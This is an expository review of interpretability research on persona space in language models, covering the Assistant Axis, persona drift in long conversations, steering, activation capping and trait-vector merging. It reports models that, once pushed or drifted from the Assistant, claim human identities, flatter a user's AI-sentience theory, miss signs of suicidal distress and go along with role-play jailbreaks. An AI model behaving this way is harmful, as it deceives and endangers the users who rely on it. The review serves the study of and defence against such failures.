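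Later components are less similar across the models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from swarms and hives to teenagers and amateurs (a correlation of 0.89 between the two models), but in Gemma it runs from informal roles such as chef and bartender to systematic ones such as theorist. The third components of Qwen and Llama correlate at only 0.56, and Gemma's is nearly unrelated to either.

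Lu and colleagues then located the default Assistant on each component, using a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. The Assistant is extreme on the first component, only 0.03 from the nearest end, but more ordinary on the other nine of the top ten, where it is between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end. The roles most similar to it include generalist, interpreter and synthesizer.

Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's mean activation minus the average role vector, using only fully role-played characters for that average. At the middle layer, the axis has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in all three models. A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the two directions are related but not interchangeable. In a fourth model, Llama 3.1 70B, the first component didn't clearly separate Assistant-like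 roles from others, and the default Assistant wasn't at the end of that component. For this reason, they recommend using the difference of averages rather than the first component.

### How the choice of roles shapes the map

How Lu and colleagues built their sample may have helped make Assistant-likeness the main direction. At least 102 roles in Llama and 188 in Qwen have two vectors, one from responses that never mention being an AI and one from responses that do. The two vectors differ mainly in how much of the Assistant remains, so including both adds variance along that direction.

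A different list of roles gives a different main direction. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, chose 75 social roles on five levels, from individuals such as a worried parent to national and global actors such as the president of the World Bank. They used the same 240 questions, and one of their models was also Qwen 3 32B, again at its middle layer. In that model, the first component explained 46% of the variance and ran almost exactly from small-scale to large-scale roles. In the two smaller models where they made the comparison, this direction had cosines of only 0.23 and 0.35 with the Assistant Axis. It looks more like Lu and colleagues' second component in Qwen, which separates collective roles from individual ones.

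The first component is the direction in which a particular cast of characters differs most, so Assistant-likeness might not come first in a different cast. The strong agreement between models in Lu and colleagues' study is still informative, because the three companies' models could have arranged the same cast differently.

Lu and colleagues' second map uses persona vectors for 240 traits instead of role vectors. The traits calm, methodical and conscientious are at one end of the first component, and flippant, mercurial and bitter are near the other. This map is more consistent across models than the role map, and the correlations between models on the first three components are all at least 0.70. The second component runs from analytical to intuitive traits in Qwen and Llama, and the third from accessible to erudite ones.

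These directions also account for some of the variation in ordinary use. Lu and colleagues found that the persona components explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model, across 18,777 Assistant responses from a public collection of chats. They think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses. Most of these responses presumably come from the default Assistant, yet they differ considerably along directions that separate characters. Either the Assistant covers a wide region of persona space, or the directions also encode topic and style.

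### How much of the map comes from pretraining

Lu and colleagues suggest that models inherit these directions from their pretraining text. To test this, they gave the chat version of Gemma's responses to the base version and repeated the analysis on the base model's activations. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's, and the default Assistant was again at one end of the first component.

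However, the base model only read these responses. The chat model had written all of them, including the Assistant's. A ghost's lament and a consultant's advice are very different texts, and representing them differently helps a model predict text well. The match therefore suggests that the base model already distinguished these kinds of writing in much the same way. It doesn't show that the base model would produce the same characters if it wrote the answers itself, or that it had an Assistant persona before post-training.

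Individual role vectors matched even more closely, with cosines above 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because raw role vectors contain everything the responses have in common, which pushes their cosines towards 1. The main text and an appendix give the same lists of roles for Gemma's components, but the appendix labels them as the base model's, so one of the tables is probably mislabelled.

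A steering test gives better evidence of inheritance because the base models wrote the text. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from chat models and added it to the activations of base Gemma 2 27B and base Llama 3.1 70B while the models completed openings such as "My job is to". The completions described supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, more often, and religious purposes less often. The direction evidently had a meaning before post-training, but one closer to "helpful professional" than to "AI assistant". Lu and colleagues conclude that associations such as being an AI came later.

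Anthropic goes further in its summary of the research, saying that axes extracted from base models and from their chat versions looked very similar. The closest comparison in the paper uses Gemma, with both versions processing the same text.

### What an average hides

A role vector averages over as many as 1,200 responses, so a map of role vectors can show two characters as clearly separate even when their individual responses overlap heavily. Suppose two characters' average positions on some axis differ by 3, and individual responses from each have a standard deviation of 10. With 1,200 independent responses, each average has a standard error of about 10/√1200, or 0.3, so the characters look clearly separate on the map. But a guess at the character based on the position of one response would be right only about 56% of the time. The difference between the characters accounts for 1.5²/(1.5²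 + 10²), or about 2%, of the variance among individual responses.

Whether personas have regions depends on this spread, and we can learn little about it from the results on role averages. For one figure, Lu and colleagues projected 912,000 individual responses onto the Assistant Axis, including responses written under role prompts and trait prompts. The average default response was at about the 25th percentile. Whichever end the percentile is counted from, at least about a quarter of the responses were closer to the Assistant end than the average default response was, even though the Assistant is almost at the edge of the map of averages. Many of these responses came from prompts that asked for traits such as being methodical, so some may have been very Assistant-like. Even so, other prompts clearly led models into the part of the axis where the default Assistant is.

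Qin and colleagues compare the differences between roles more directly with the variation around them. They had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B process the same text in every role, instead of writing new text for each one. The roles still fell in nearly the same order from small-scale to large-scale (rank correlations with the five levels were 0.93 and 0.96), so the order doesn't depend only on the words each role tends to use.

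A related experiment also varied the roles' emotional tone and formality. Immediately after the role prompt, a role's level explained 94% of the variance that the other factors left unexplained in Qwen, and 74% in Llama. While the models processed the shared text, level explained only 4% in Qwen and 15% in Llama, though the averages of the five levels remained in almost perfect order. These results cover only one axis, and the roles might be easier to tell apart along several axes at once.

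### What roles share with the Assistant

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines what personas consist of rather than where they lie. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large set. Many features have a recognisable meaning. The researchers had Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model, answer emotional messages as the default Assistant or as one of four characters: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. In a third condition, the model wrote stories about characters who express emotions.

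At the middle of the three layers Danilov and colleagues studied, the Assistant and the role-played characters shared 44 features, while the Assistant and the stories shared only seven. Strengthening some features made the model behave more like the Assistant. In the two deeper layers, these features were partly active during role-play but not in stories. The researchers conclude that a role-played character keeps a core of the Assistant and adds features for style and subject matter, increasingly so in later layers. They report that their main findings also held in Llama 3.1 8B.

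If this is right, the dog persona is partly the Assistant playing a dog, and the role prompt doesn't move the model from the Assistant's region into a separate one. But the evidence on Assistant-inducing features is limited because there are so few of them, eight at the earliest layer and two at the deepest. The researchers also discarded features that were about equally active in all conditions, so the counts leave out much of what the conditions share.

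Danilov and colleagues also found features that separate detached answers from immersed role-play and storytelling, which they call Immersive Simulation Mode. These features could mark a real boundary, though the same boundary may look abrupt in one model and gradual in another. In Gemma, a user's strong emotion sometimes triggered this mode immediately, even when the model was supposed to be the default Assistant, and the answers became theatrical. Llama shifted into the mode over several turns.

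### Recurrence across prompts, layers and languages

Qin and colleagues found the same order of roles across five styles of role prompt. The five levels stayed in order at 59 of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and at all 80 layers in Llama 3.1 70B. The direction separating the roles was less stable. In the smaller Qwen model, the axis measured at the end of the role prompt had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with the axis measured over the model's responses. A region of activation space found at one point in a conversation may therefore not be in the same place at another.

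In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted a separate Assistant Axis from Qwen 3 32B in each of 31 languages, using 30 of Lu and colleagues' roles and 50 of their questions. This smaller sample was enough in English, where the axis had a cosine of 0.96 with the published one. The cosine between the English axis and those of the other languages ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.74.

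Noise explains little of the difference between the Swahili and English axes. Two separate English runs had a cosine similarity of 0.97, and two Swahili runs had 0.89. Correcting for noise in both languages raises the similarity between the Swahili and English axes only from 0.38 to 0.38/√(0.97 × 0.89), or about 0.41. Similarity was generally higher for languages with more text on the web, but Chinese was an exception, with a cosine of 0.62. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese Assistant may have an extra rule-following component, since Qwen models decline some political questions in Chinese.

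An axis is a difference between two averages, so its direction could change because of the Assistant, the role-played characters, or both. Translation may also have contributed, because GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts and no human checked them. But Yoo and colleagues also measured the Assistant's position separately. In all 30 other languages, the default Assistant was farther from the Assistant end of the English axis than it was in English, and the gap was larger for languages with less text on the web. If the Assistant has a region in Qwen, it must either be wide enough to include these differences or vary by language.

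### Clusters or a continuum

Principal component analysis (PCA) cannot show whether characters form clusters. Suppose four characters are at −3, −1, 1 and 3 on an axis, and four others form two tight pairs at about −2.24 and 2.24. Both sets have a variance of about 5, so PCA does not distinguish them, although only the second has a large gap in the middle. The small number of components could therefore fit either separate regions or a smooth space.

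*Beyond Static Personas* reports that activations for 1,200 questions on each of four topics, all within one personality domain, clustered by topic. These clusters represent topics rather than characters. The paper used linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the directions that best separate groups the researcher has already labelled, so some of the separation comes from the method. Some of the clusters overlapped, which the paper interprets as evidence of a continuous space.

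Qin and colleagues' results look more like a continuum. In Qwen3-8B, the average positions of the five levels on the axis were 0.5, 11.1, 17.3, 22.6 and 23.3. The middle level fell between the others even though the researchers hadn't used it to build the axis. But they had chosen roles to fill a scale, so intermediate positions were to be expected. The two highest levels also barely differ.

The evidence so far suggests that the characters a model plays on request lie on a continuum. Roles fall in order along shared directions, they keep some of the Assistant's features, and individual responses vary widely around the averages. A direct test would require comparing individual responses from many characters and looking for gaps between them.

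### The case for discrete persona regions

Beckmann and Butlin defend the opposite view, at least for a few personas. They start from three hypotheses:

- Persona vectors act as gateways, so that a single direction changes behaviour in almost every context.
- Together, these vectors form a space with few dimensions.
- This space contains discrete regions, or basins of attraction, that correspond to coherent personas.

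They consider the first hypothesis well supported, the second promising but based only on Lu and colleagues' study, and the third only partly supported. They propose three candidate basins, which a model should settle into and be hard to move out of.

They are most confident about the Assistant, because post-training concentrates the model on this persona and users have to apply pressure to dislodge it. But Lu and colleagues describe models as only loosely tethered to the Assistant. In their long conversations, the content of the latest user message predicted the next response's position on the Assistant Axis fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), and they conclude that this message matters more than the model's previous position. If the Assistant were a basin, the previous position should matter a good deal. The result isn't decisive, because what a user writes also depends on the conversation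 so far.

The second candidate is the "evil" persona from work on emergent misalignment. Beckmann and Butlin cite Soligo and colleagues (2025), who found that training on bad medical advice and training on extreme sports shifted models in very similar directions. They also cite Ududec and colleagues (2026), who found that a model is hard to steer back once it has entered this persona during a conversation. This resistance would be expected if the persona were a basin. The similar directions are weaker evidence, because models can move in the same direction and still end up in different places.

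The third is a persona that claims to be conscious. Beckmann and Butlin call it Aura, a name the philosopher David Chalmers proposed for the entities people tell him they have met in chatbots. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, Qwen gradually began to talk like this. Its activations moved steadily away from the Assistant and then fluctuated within a range, which Beckmann and Butlin take as a sign of a region. But a steady drift could also happen on a continuum, and the range is on a single axis, the Assistant Axis. A position on that axis can't identify a persona, because angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant, yet Lu and colleagues found that playing a demon led to more harmful answers afterwards.

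Beckmann and Butlin respond to the evidence for a continuum with a good argument that most roles aren't personas. A helpful Assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model with a deeply induced Voldemort persona does not. They regard roles as shallow profiles on top of a few deeper personas, which fits Danilov and colleagues' finding that role-played characters keep part of the Assistant. Hundreds of roles could then form a continuum while the personas underneath remained discrete. If so, Lu and colleagues' map mostly shows roles and provides little support for either a space of personas or regions within it.

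### What regions would mean for counting minds

Beckmann and Butlin are interested in regions because they want to know which part of the system would be the mind, if a language model has anything like one. One answer is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. They defend this view because attention carries forward information that isn't in the transcript. For example, when Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before the line began and guided the words leading up to the rhyme.

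They add two other answers. On the instance-persona view, a mind lasts only as long as one persona is active in a conversation, so the conversation in which Qwen became Aura contained two minds in succession. Each would have coherent values, which makes its behaviour easier to explain and gives it clearer interests if it can be harmed. The main difficulty is that the new persona can access everything the old one processed. This resembles the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after a brain injury but who, people usually say, remained one person.

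On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a running model that produces a given persona, in any conversation where it appears. A user who lost an account and got Aura to reappear in a new conversation would be talking to the same mind. But no memories would carry over between the two conversations, and Aura could believe contradictory things in two conversations at once.

The virtual instance view doesn't need persona regions. The instance-persona view needs some way to tell when a persona has changed, and regions would be one way to do that. Beckmann and Butlin concede that the model-persona view seems to need discrete regions, because otherwise there is no principled way to identify the same persona in another conversation. The model-persona view therefore has the least support from the current maps. Its proponents would also have to decide whether Qwen's Assistant in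 Swahili and in English is one mind or two.

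## What steering and long conversations show about persona stability

If the Assistant is a basin, as Beckmann and Butlin suggest, a model should resist small pushes away from it and tend to return after larger ones. A map of average activations can't test this because it shows where the characters are, not how a model moves between them. Lu and colleagues therefore pushed the activations of the three models they had mapped and followed the models through long conversations.

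### Steering along the Assistant Axis

To steer a model, Lu and colleagues added a vector along the Assistant Axis at a middle layer, at every token:

h ← h + s·n·v

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the model's activations at that layer in a public collection of chats, and s is the steering strength. At a strength of 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical activation. Negative strengths push the model away from the Assistant.

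Lu and colleagues' main test used 50 roles near the Assistant end of the axis, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer. Models typically play these roles while still saying that they are an AI. They wrote four system prompts for each role and combined them with five questions, including "Who are you?" and "Where did you come from?", for a total of 1,000 prompts. DeepSeek-V3 then judged whether the model answered each prompt as the Assistant, a human, a nonhuman character with a name like "AccountBot", or a mystical figure.

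Steering slightly away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to drop their AI identity, but the identities they adopted instead differed by model. Llama dropped its AI identity most often, and about half of its new characters were human. Gemma rarely claimed to be human. Qwen usually did, and it made up a life story. When playing an economist, Qwen normally answered that a lab at Alibaba had developed it, but after steering it named São Paulo as its birthplace.

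With stronger steering, the models began to write in a mystical, theatrical style. Gemma, in the role of a judge, wrote, "I am the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft". Llama, in the role of a planner, called itself Ka'zion and wrote of whispers from the cosmos. Qwen also wrote in this style under the most extreme steering, though it often kept inventing human biographies.

The theatrical voice may result from how the axis is built, because steering away from the Assistant means steering towards the average of all the other roles, which include ghosts, oracles and bards. It may also be the kind of degraded text that very strong steering tends to produce. Either way, it is poor evidence for a second stable region at the far end of the axis.

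These results also can't show whether the Assistant's region has a sharp boundary. If each of the 1,000 prompts had one at a different steering strength, the share of non-Assistant answers would still rise smoothly as the strength increased. Finding a sharp boundary would require increasing the strength in many small steps on a single prompt, as Janiak and colleagues did for next-word predictions.

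Steering models towards the Assistant made them significantly less likely to go along with jailbreaks that ask them to play a harmful character. Mostly, they gave harmless answers to the same questions instead.

Danilov and colleagues got a similar effect in Gemma 3 4B by strengthening or weakening a small set of individual features, which moved the model between the Assistant and its role-played characters. They confirmed the shift by reading the text and by measuring activations along an axis like Lu and colleagues'. Nearly all of these features were almost inactive when the model answered as the Assistant. On average, 19% of their activation occurred in role-play and 76% in stories. Danilov and colleagues suggest that the model may distinguish the Assistant from a role partly by the same mechanism it uses to distinguish the Assistant from fiction. This might help explain why a model pushed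 away from the Assistant starts to sound like a character in a novel.

### Drift in conversation

A model's activations also move during a conversation, without any steering. Lu and colleagues had a frontier model play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks, and philosophical discussions about AI. For each kind, they wrote five user profiles with 20 topics each, which gave 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The model under study had no system prompt. To check that the results didn't depend on one simulated user, they repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user.

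For each turn, researchers averaged each model's response activations across conversations and projected the average onto the Assistant Axis. In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed in the Assistant's range. In therapy and philosophy conversations, all three models moved well towards the other end of the axis, whichever model played the user. Llama drifted most in discussions about AI subjectivity. Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because the users asked for particular creative voices.

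Some conversations ended early. Lu and colleagues kept any turn that at least ten conversations had reached, so a late point on a curve may average over fewer and different conversations than an early one. The average can also fall steadily even if the values for individual conversations drop suddenly at different turns.

Lu and colleagues then grouped the user messages by meaning to see which ones preceded high and low projections.

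| Messages before responses near the Assistant end | Messages before responses far from it |
|---|---|
| Requests for a limited task, such as a checklist | Pressure to reflect on the model's own nature |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe what its experience feels like |
| Editing and refinement | Requests for a specific authorial voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Emotionally vulnerable disclosures |

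The content of a message predicted the position of the next response well, as the previous section described, but it predicted the change from the model's previous response poorly (R² of 0.10). A model whose persona has no inertia could produce the same low figure, so the figure doesn't show that a single message can't move the persona far. Suppose the position of a response depends only on the latest message plus noise, so that the persona drifts only because the user's messages drift. Suppose also that the message explains 65% of the variance in position and that, because users tend to stay on topic, the effects of successive messages have a correlation of 0.55. The latest message would then explain about 10% of the variance in the change between responses.

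One of Lu and colleagues' case studies offers better evidence of persistence. At the start of a conversation, Qwen took on the role of a broker in insider information, and its projection fell. The user then asked ordinary questions that called for explanations, and the projection gradually returned to the Assistant's range. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence that the Assistant attracts the model back, although the ordinary questions alone could have caused the return. After the projection had recovered, Qwen refused the next harmful request in only half of the runs. Without any role prompt, the three models gave harmful answers to such requests at most 4.5% of the time. The role, or the transcript in which Qwen had played it, therefore still influenced the model after its projection looked normal.

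A larger experiment also suggests that position on the axis only partly predicts harmful responses. Lu and colleagues had the models answer an unrelated question in each of 275 roles, then answer one of 440 harmful questions. The first response's position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful second responses at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variance. Harmful responses very rarely followed first responses near the Assistant end. Farther from that end, the rate also depended on the role, as with the angels and demons mentioned earlier.

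### Activation capping

If harmful behaviour becomes possible when a model leaves the Assistant's range, keeping it in that range should prevent some of the harm. Lu and colleagues tested this with activation capping, which changes an activation only when its projection falls too low:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the activation onto the axis, and τ is the minimum. With an axis of (0.6, 0.8) and a minimum of 4, an activation at (4, 6) has a projection of 7.2, so the formula doesn't change it. An activation at (1, 2) has a projection of 2.2, so the formula adds 1.8 times the axis and moves the activation to (2.08, 3.44), where the projection is 4. The component perpendicular to the axis stays the same. Ordinary steering would move both activations by the same amount.

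Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once. The best settings used layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. In both models, the best minimum was the 25th percentile of projections, close to the average for default responses. A minimum that high must change many ordinary responses as well as those of a model that has drifted.

With these settings, the rate of harmful responses to role-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings raised the scores slightly. However, Lu and colleagues chose the best of many settings and reported its results on the same kinds of test, which may make capping look somewhat better than it is. They also compared settings by adding up the changes on the four tests, so a gain on one could offset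 a loss on another. None of the tests measured whether the models became worse at fiction or deliberate role-play.

With capping, Qwen still played the broker, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives. This fits Beckmann and Butlin's distinction between a role and the deeper persona that plays it, since capping seems to have kept the Assistant as the persona playing the broker.

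Lu and colleagues also replayed, with capping, conversations that had gone wrong without it. In one, a user whose family was worried had a theory about AI sentience, and Qwen had called the user a pioneer. In another, Llama had failed to recognise that a user was suicidal. With capping, Qwen discussed the theory more cautiously, and Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. The replays reused the original user messages, so they can't show how a user would have reacted to the better answers.

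Capping defines a region only weakly, because it sets a lower limit in one direction and leaves every other direction free. Its success shows that low projections contribute to harmful behaviour, but not that the Assistant occupies a bounded area. The right limit may also depend on the language. Yoo and colleagues built a persona vector for the Assistant in Qwen 3 32B by contrasting it with five roles from the opposite end of the axis. The vector was about half as long in low-resource languages, which have little text on the web, as in high-resource ones (8.85 against 17.47). The Assistant and the other roles are evidently closer together in low-resource languages, so a limit set on English responses could be too strict there.

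### Evidence from deployed models

The three models in Lu and colleagues' study were not at the frontier. Only Qwen had reasoning training, and the researchers turned its thinking mode off. All three were dense models, which use all their weights for every token. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers 23 newer frontier models from 10 organisations, working as agents in long coding sessions. It relies on judges who score the text, and does not measure activations.

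Some of these models drifted substantially, mainly in their tone and how they described their identity. Neither a model's family nor its level of reasoning alone predicted how much it drifted. The drift also appeared in two other sessions that the researchers had set aside.

This seems to contradict Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps a model in its Assistant persona. But their coding conversations lasted at most 15 turns, and the two studies measured different things. *ContextEcho* scores text, so it can't show where these models are in persona space. A model might become terse or informal over a long session without moving far along the Assistant Axis.

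Two of its results bear on what keeps drift going. Compaction, in which a summary replaces the earlier part of a session, did not reliably reset the drift, so the model doesn't seem to need the full transcript to keep its altered manner. A one-off "anchor" largely restored the intended tone. That would fit Lu and colleagues' view that recent input matters most, but the anchor also raised scores to the top of the scale for models that had barely drifted. It probably resets tone in general rather than specifically undoing drift.

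### Pushing single neurons

An online library that appeared in October 2026 records how a model's stated identity responds to a much smaller intervention, pushing a single MLP neuron up or down. MLP neurons are the units in the part of each layer that handles one token at a time. The library contains one model's replies to "Who are you?" with each of its 442,368 neurons pushed up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI.

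Each of the 34,220 replies that claimed a new identity answered a single question, which can't show that the character would reappear on another topic or keep the same values. They therefore shouldn't be counted as 34,220 personas stored in the model. Another 35,074 replies were off-topic, so many of the pushes must have disrupted the model in a general way, and that disruption could have produced some of the new identities. Showing that a neuron helps to produce a particular persona would require getting the same character from it across many questions and comparing the push with random changes of the same size.

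The library is more useful as a reason to be cautious about other steering experiments. If changing one neuron can sometimes make a model claim a new identity, the same result from a much larger vector doesn't prove that the vector represents personas. Lu and colleagues found that steering with the Assistant Axis and with the first principal component of their role map had similar effects, but they don't report steering with random vectors of the same length. Stronger evidence for their axis is that steering in its two directions has opposite effects.

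### Describing a trait and acting on it

A steering vector that changes how a model answers "Who are you?" may not change the choices the model makes. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They measured behaviour with two gambling tasks, one in which the model decides how many cards to turn over and one in which it decides how far to inflate a balloon that can burst. They measured self-report with two questionnaires, one on general personality and one on willingness to take specific risks.

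The steering vectors came from three kinds of material: instructions to take or avoid risks in a task, the model's own choices in a task, and descriptions of a risk-taking personality. The third group included a vector made with the persona-vector procedure from the first section. An effect counted only if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random vectors.

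| Source of the vector | Tests where choices changed | Tests where self-report changed |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Personality descriptions | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

The models readily described themselves as risk-takers but did not take more risks, even at higher steering strengths. The vectors from the models' own choices had very large effects on behaviour, but only 7% of the effect carried over from one gambling task to the other.

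Task instructions seemed to affect both, but largely because of their wording. One instruction told the model to flip as many cards as possible, so its vector may simply have pushed the model toward large numbers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed 12 directions that represented such cues, the vectors from instructions kept only 32% of their effect on choices, while those from the models' own choices kept 74%.

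The vectors that changed a model's choices were nearly perpendicular to those that changed its self-report. Each kind kept at least 92% of its effect after Kocielnik and colleagues subtracted what it shared with the other. When they combined one vector of each kind, self-report and behaviour usually moved in the same direction. When they reversed the self-report part, the two moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, so a model could describe itself as cautious while gambling more.

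The study covers only one trait and single decisions, and trait vectors sometimes do change choices. Sun and Zhang's altruism vector, for example, made a model give away more money. But the separation between self-description and action matters because the definition of a persona includes both. If different directions control the two, the persona may not be a single position that steering can reach. Lu and colleagues' test with introspective questions shows only that their axis changes self-description. Their results on harmful requests are better evidence that it also affects behaviour.

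### Probes that change with the persona

Researchers also use directions to read a model's state without changing it. A truth probe, for example, is a classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) applied truth and morality probes to eight models that had adopted either a liberal or a conservative persona. All but one of the statistically significant differences between the personas went in the expected direction, with a political statement getting a higher probability of being true under the persona that agrees with it. The exception was the truth probe on conservative statements in Gemma 3 4B.

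A persona may change a probe's output without changing what the model believes, because the probe might respond to what the character would say. The model also might not use the probe's direction to produce its answer. To test that, researchers would have to remove the direction and see whether the answers change.

A careful choice of statements can at least address the first problem. In *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) study characters such as Aristotle, who would say that the Sun orbits the Earth. Their post about the study describes comparing two sets of statements on the same topics, one that the character would have believed and one that the character would have rejected. All the statements are false by today's standards, so any difference between the sets must come from the character's views rather than from whether the statements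 are true.

The directions themselves may also shift. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the vector extracted for a trait such as assertiveness depended on which persona the model had been prompted to adopt. The differences between vectors corresponded to differences in how well steering and probes worked. A direction measured on the Assistant may therefore become less reliable as the model moves away from the Assistant persona. If so, the lowest projections in Lu and colleagues' drift curves, which come from the conversations where the model had changed most, are also the hardest to interpret.

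## Intermediate personas made without mixed data

Researchers can create a persona between two others without mixed training data by combining the two in a model's activations or weights and choosing how much of each to use. The model's output then shows what a blended persona might look like if training on mixed data produced one.

The simplest method is to steer the model to the midpoint of a straight line between the two characters. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) tried this in *PersonaManifold* with a paediatrician who avoids conflict and a trial lawyer who thrives on it. They asked how the character would respond to a colleague who had criticised its work in front of the team. At the midpoint, the model wrote, "I would both appreciate and challenge the criticism", and then took both sides. This is more like the failed blend that Marks and colleagues describe, where a model gave two incompatible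 answers to a sum, than a moderate character. On a curved path between the same two characters, the midpoint was someone who would calmly accept the valid points and ask for a follow-up meeting to present evidence.

Xu and colleagues conclude that persona space is curved and that straight lines therefore leave the region containing coherent characters. But straight-line arithmetic often works well for single traits.

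### Adding trait vectors to activations

Most of this research uses the Big Five, a psychological model that describes personality by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extracted a persona vector from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each end of each dimension, such as outgoing and solitary for extraversion. If traits combine by addition, steering with the sum of two vectors should produce each trait as strongly as steering with that trait's vector alone.

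For some pairs it does. GPT-4.1-mini gave these scores, from 0 to 100, when the researchers added an inventive vector, a nervous vector or both:

| Vector added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

The vectors' side effect on carelessness also adds up. The inventive vector raised it by 0.7, the nervous vector by 7.7, and both together by 8.4. In another test, the researchers held an outgoing vector constant and changed the strength of a compassionate one. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion stayed within about a point of 85.

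These were favourable cases, because the inventive and nervous vectors are nearly perpendicular. Some other pairs overlap much more, although Feng and colleagues describe their trait vectors in general as approximately orthogonal. The calm and dependable vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.75, and the outgoing and careless vectors 0.64, so steering towards outgoing also moves the activations partly towards careless. The researchers attribute these overlaps to associations in the training text, where calm people tend to seem reliable.

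Addition also fails when a trait has no room to grow or barely responds. The dependable vector raised its trait only from 93.5 to 93.7. The self-interested vector raised its trait from 7.7 to 12.6, and to 20.8 at double strength. Feng and colleagues think safety training makes this trait harder to induce. However, the careless vector raised its trait from 2.8 to 83.8. Steering towards antagonism also scored 4.75 out of 5 when they applied their method to Llama 3 8B, so the resistance may be specific to one vector in one model.

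Even with a single vector, doubling the amount added can more than double the effect. Adding the nervous vector once raised nervousness by 33 points, and adding it twice raised it by 84. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a proof that personas change a model's representations approximately linearly, but the proof assumes that adding a persona vector brings the trait close to its maximum score, which the self-interested vector doesn't do.

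### Merging traits in the weights

Model merging combines models by doing arithmetic on their weights. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten times, each time on 10,000 dialogues that showed a high or low level of one Big Five trait. They subtracted the original weights from each result to get a personality vector φ, then added a multiple of it back:

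θ′ = θ + αφ

θ is the original model's weights. At α = 1 the merged model is the fine-tuned model, and at values between 0 and 1 its personality was between those of the original and fine-tuned models. Above 1, the trait became exaggerated. At α = 2, the low-agreeableness model produced the line "you're just a pawn in my game". The correlation between α and the trait's score in a personality interview was above 0.9.

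Traits can also combine with whole characters. The researchers trained a model to play Beethoven and merged in the high-extraversion vector, which raised the character's extraversion from 2.4 to 3.9 out of 5. Before the merge, the character admitted to being shy, but afterwards he answered, "Shy? Me? I am not shy. I am a master of my craft."

Merging all five traits at once worked less well, with an average correlation of 0.58 between strength and score. Sun and colleagues blame overlap between the vectors, since all ten had cosine similarities above 0.3 with each other. Randomly setting half of each vector's entries to zero and doubling the rest, a method called DaRE, raised the correlation to 0.65. The comparison with single traits isn't quite fair, because single traits went up to a strength of 2.0, while merged traits were limited to 0.4 each. The researchers set that limit because instruction-following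 got worse when the five strengths added up to more than 2. Smaller changes are harder to distinguish from noise, so the correlation would probably have fallen somewhat even without interference. But describing the five traits in a prompt gave a correlation of 0.83, so the model could evidently write as characters with these combinations of traits, and merging was a worse way to produce them.

Subtracting vectors failed most clearly. Adding the low-openness vector lowered the openness score from 4.24 to 2.06, as intended, but subtracting it also lowered the score, to 3.44. The same happened with the other four traits. (The paper describes subtracting a low-trait vector as raising the score, but this is true only relative to subtracting the high-trait vector.) If the vector had a linear effect, adding and subtracting it would move the score in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues suggest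 that every vector also contains general skills for conversing in character, so subtracting one removes those skills too. The resulting models often wrote that an AI has no feelings.

*Persona Cartography* (2026) reports better results with LoRA. The researchers trained one adapter to amplify each Big Five trait and another to suppress it, in six models of 4 to 32 billion parameters from three families. Adding two adapters to a weight matrix W gives

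W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

where s₁ and s₂ set their strengths. The traits mostly rose steadily with strength, and a negative strength inverted an adapter. For example, Gemma 3 27B tends to express growing frustration when it can't solve a puzzle, and the inverted neuroticism amplifier had much the same effect on this as the neuroticism suppressor.

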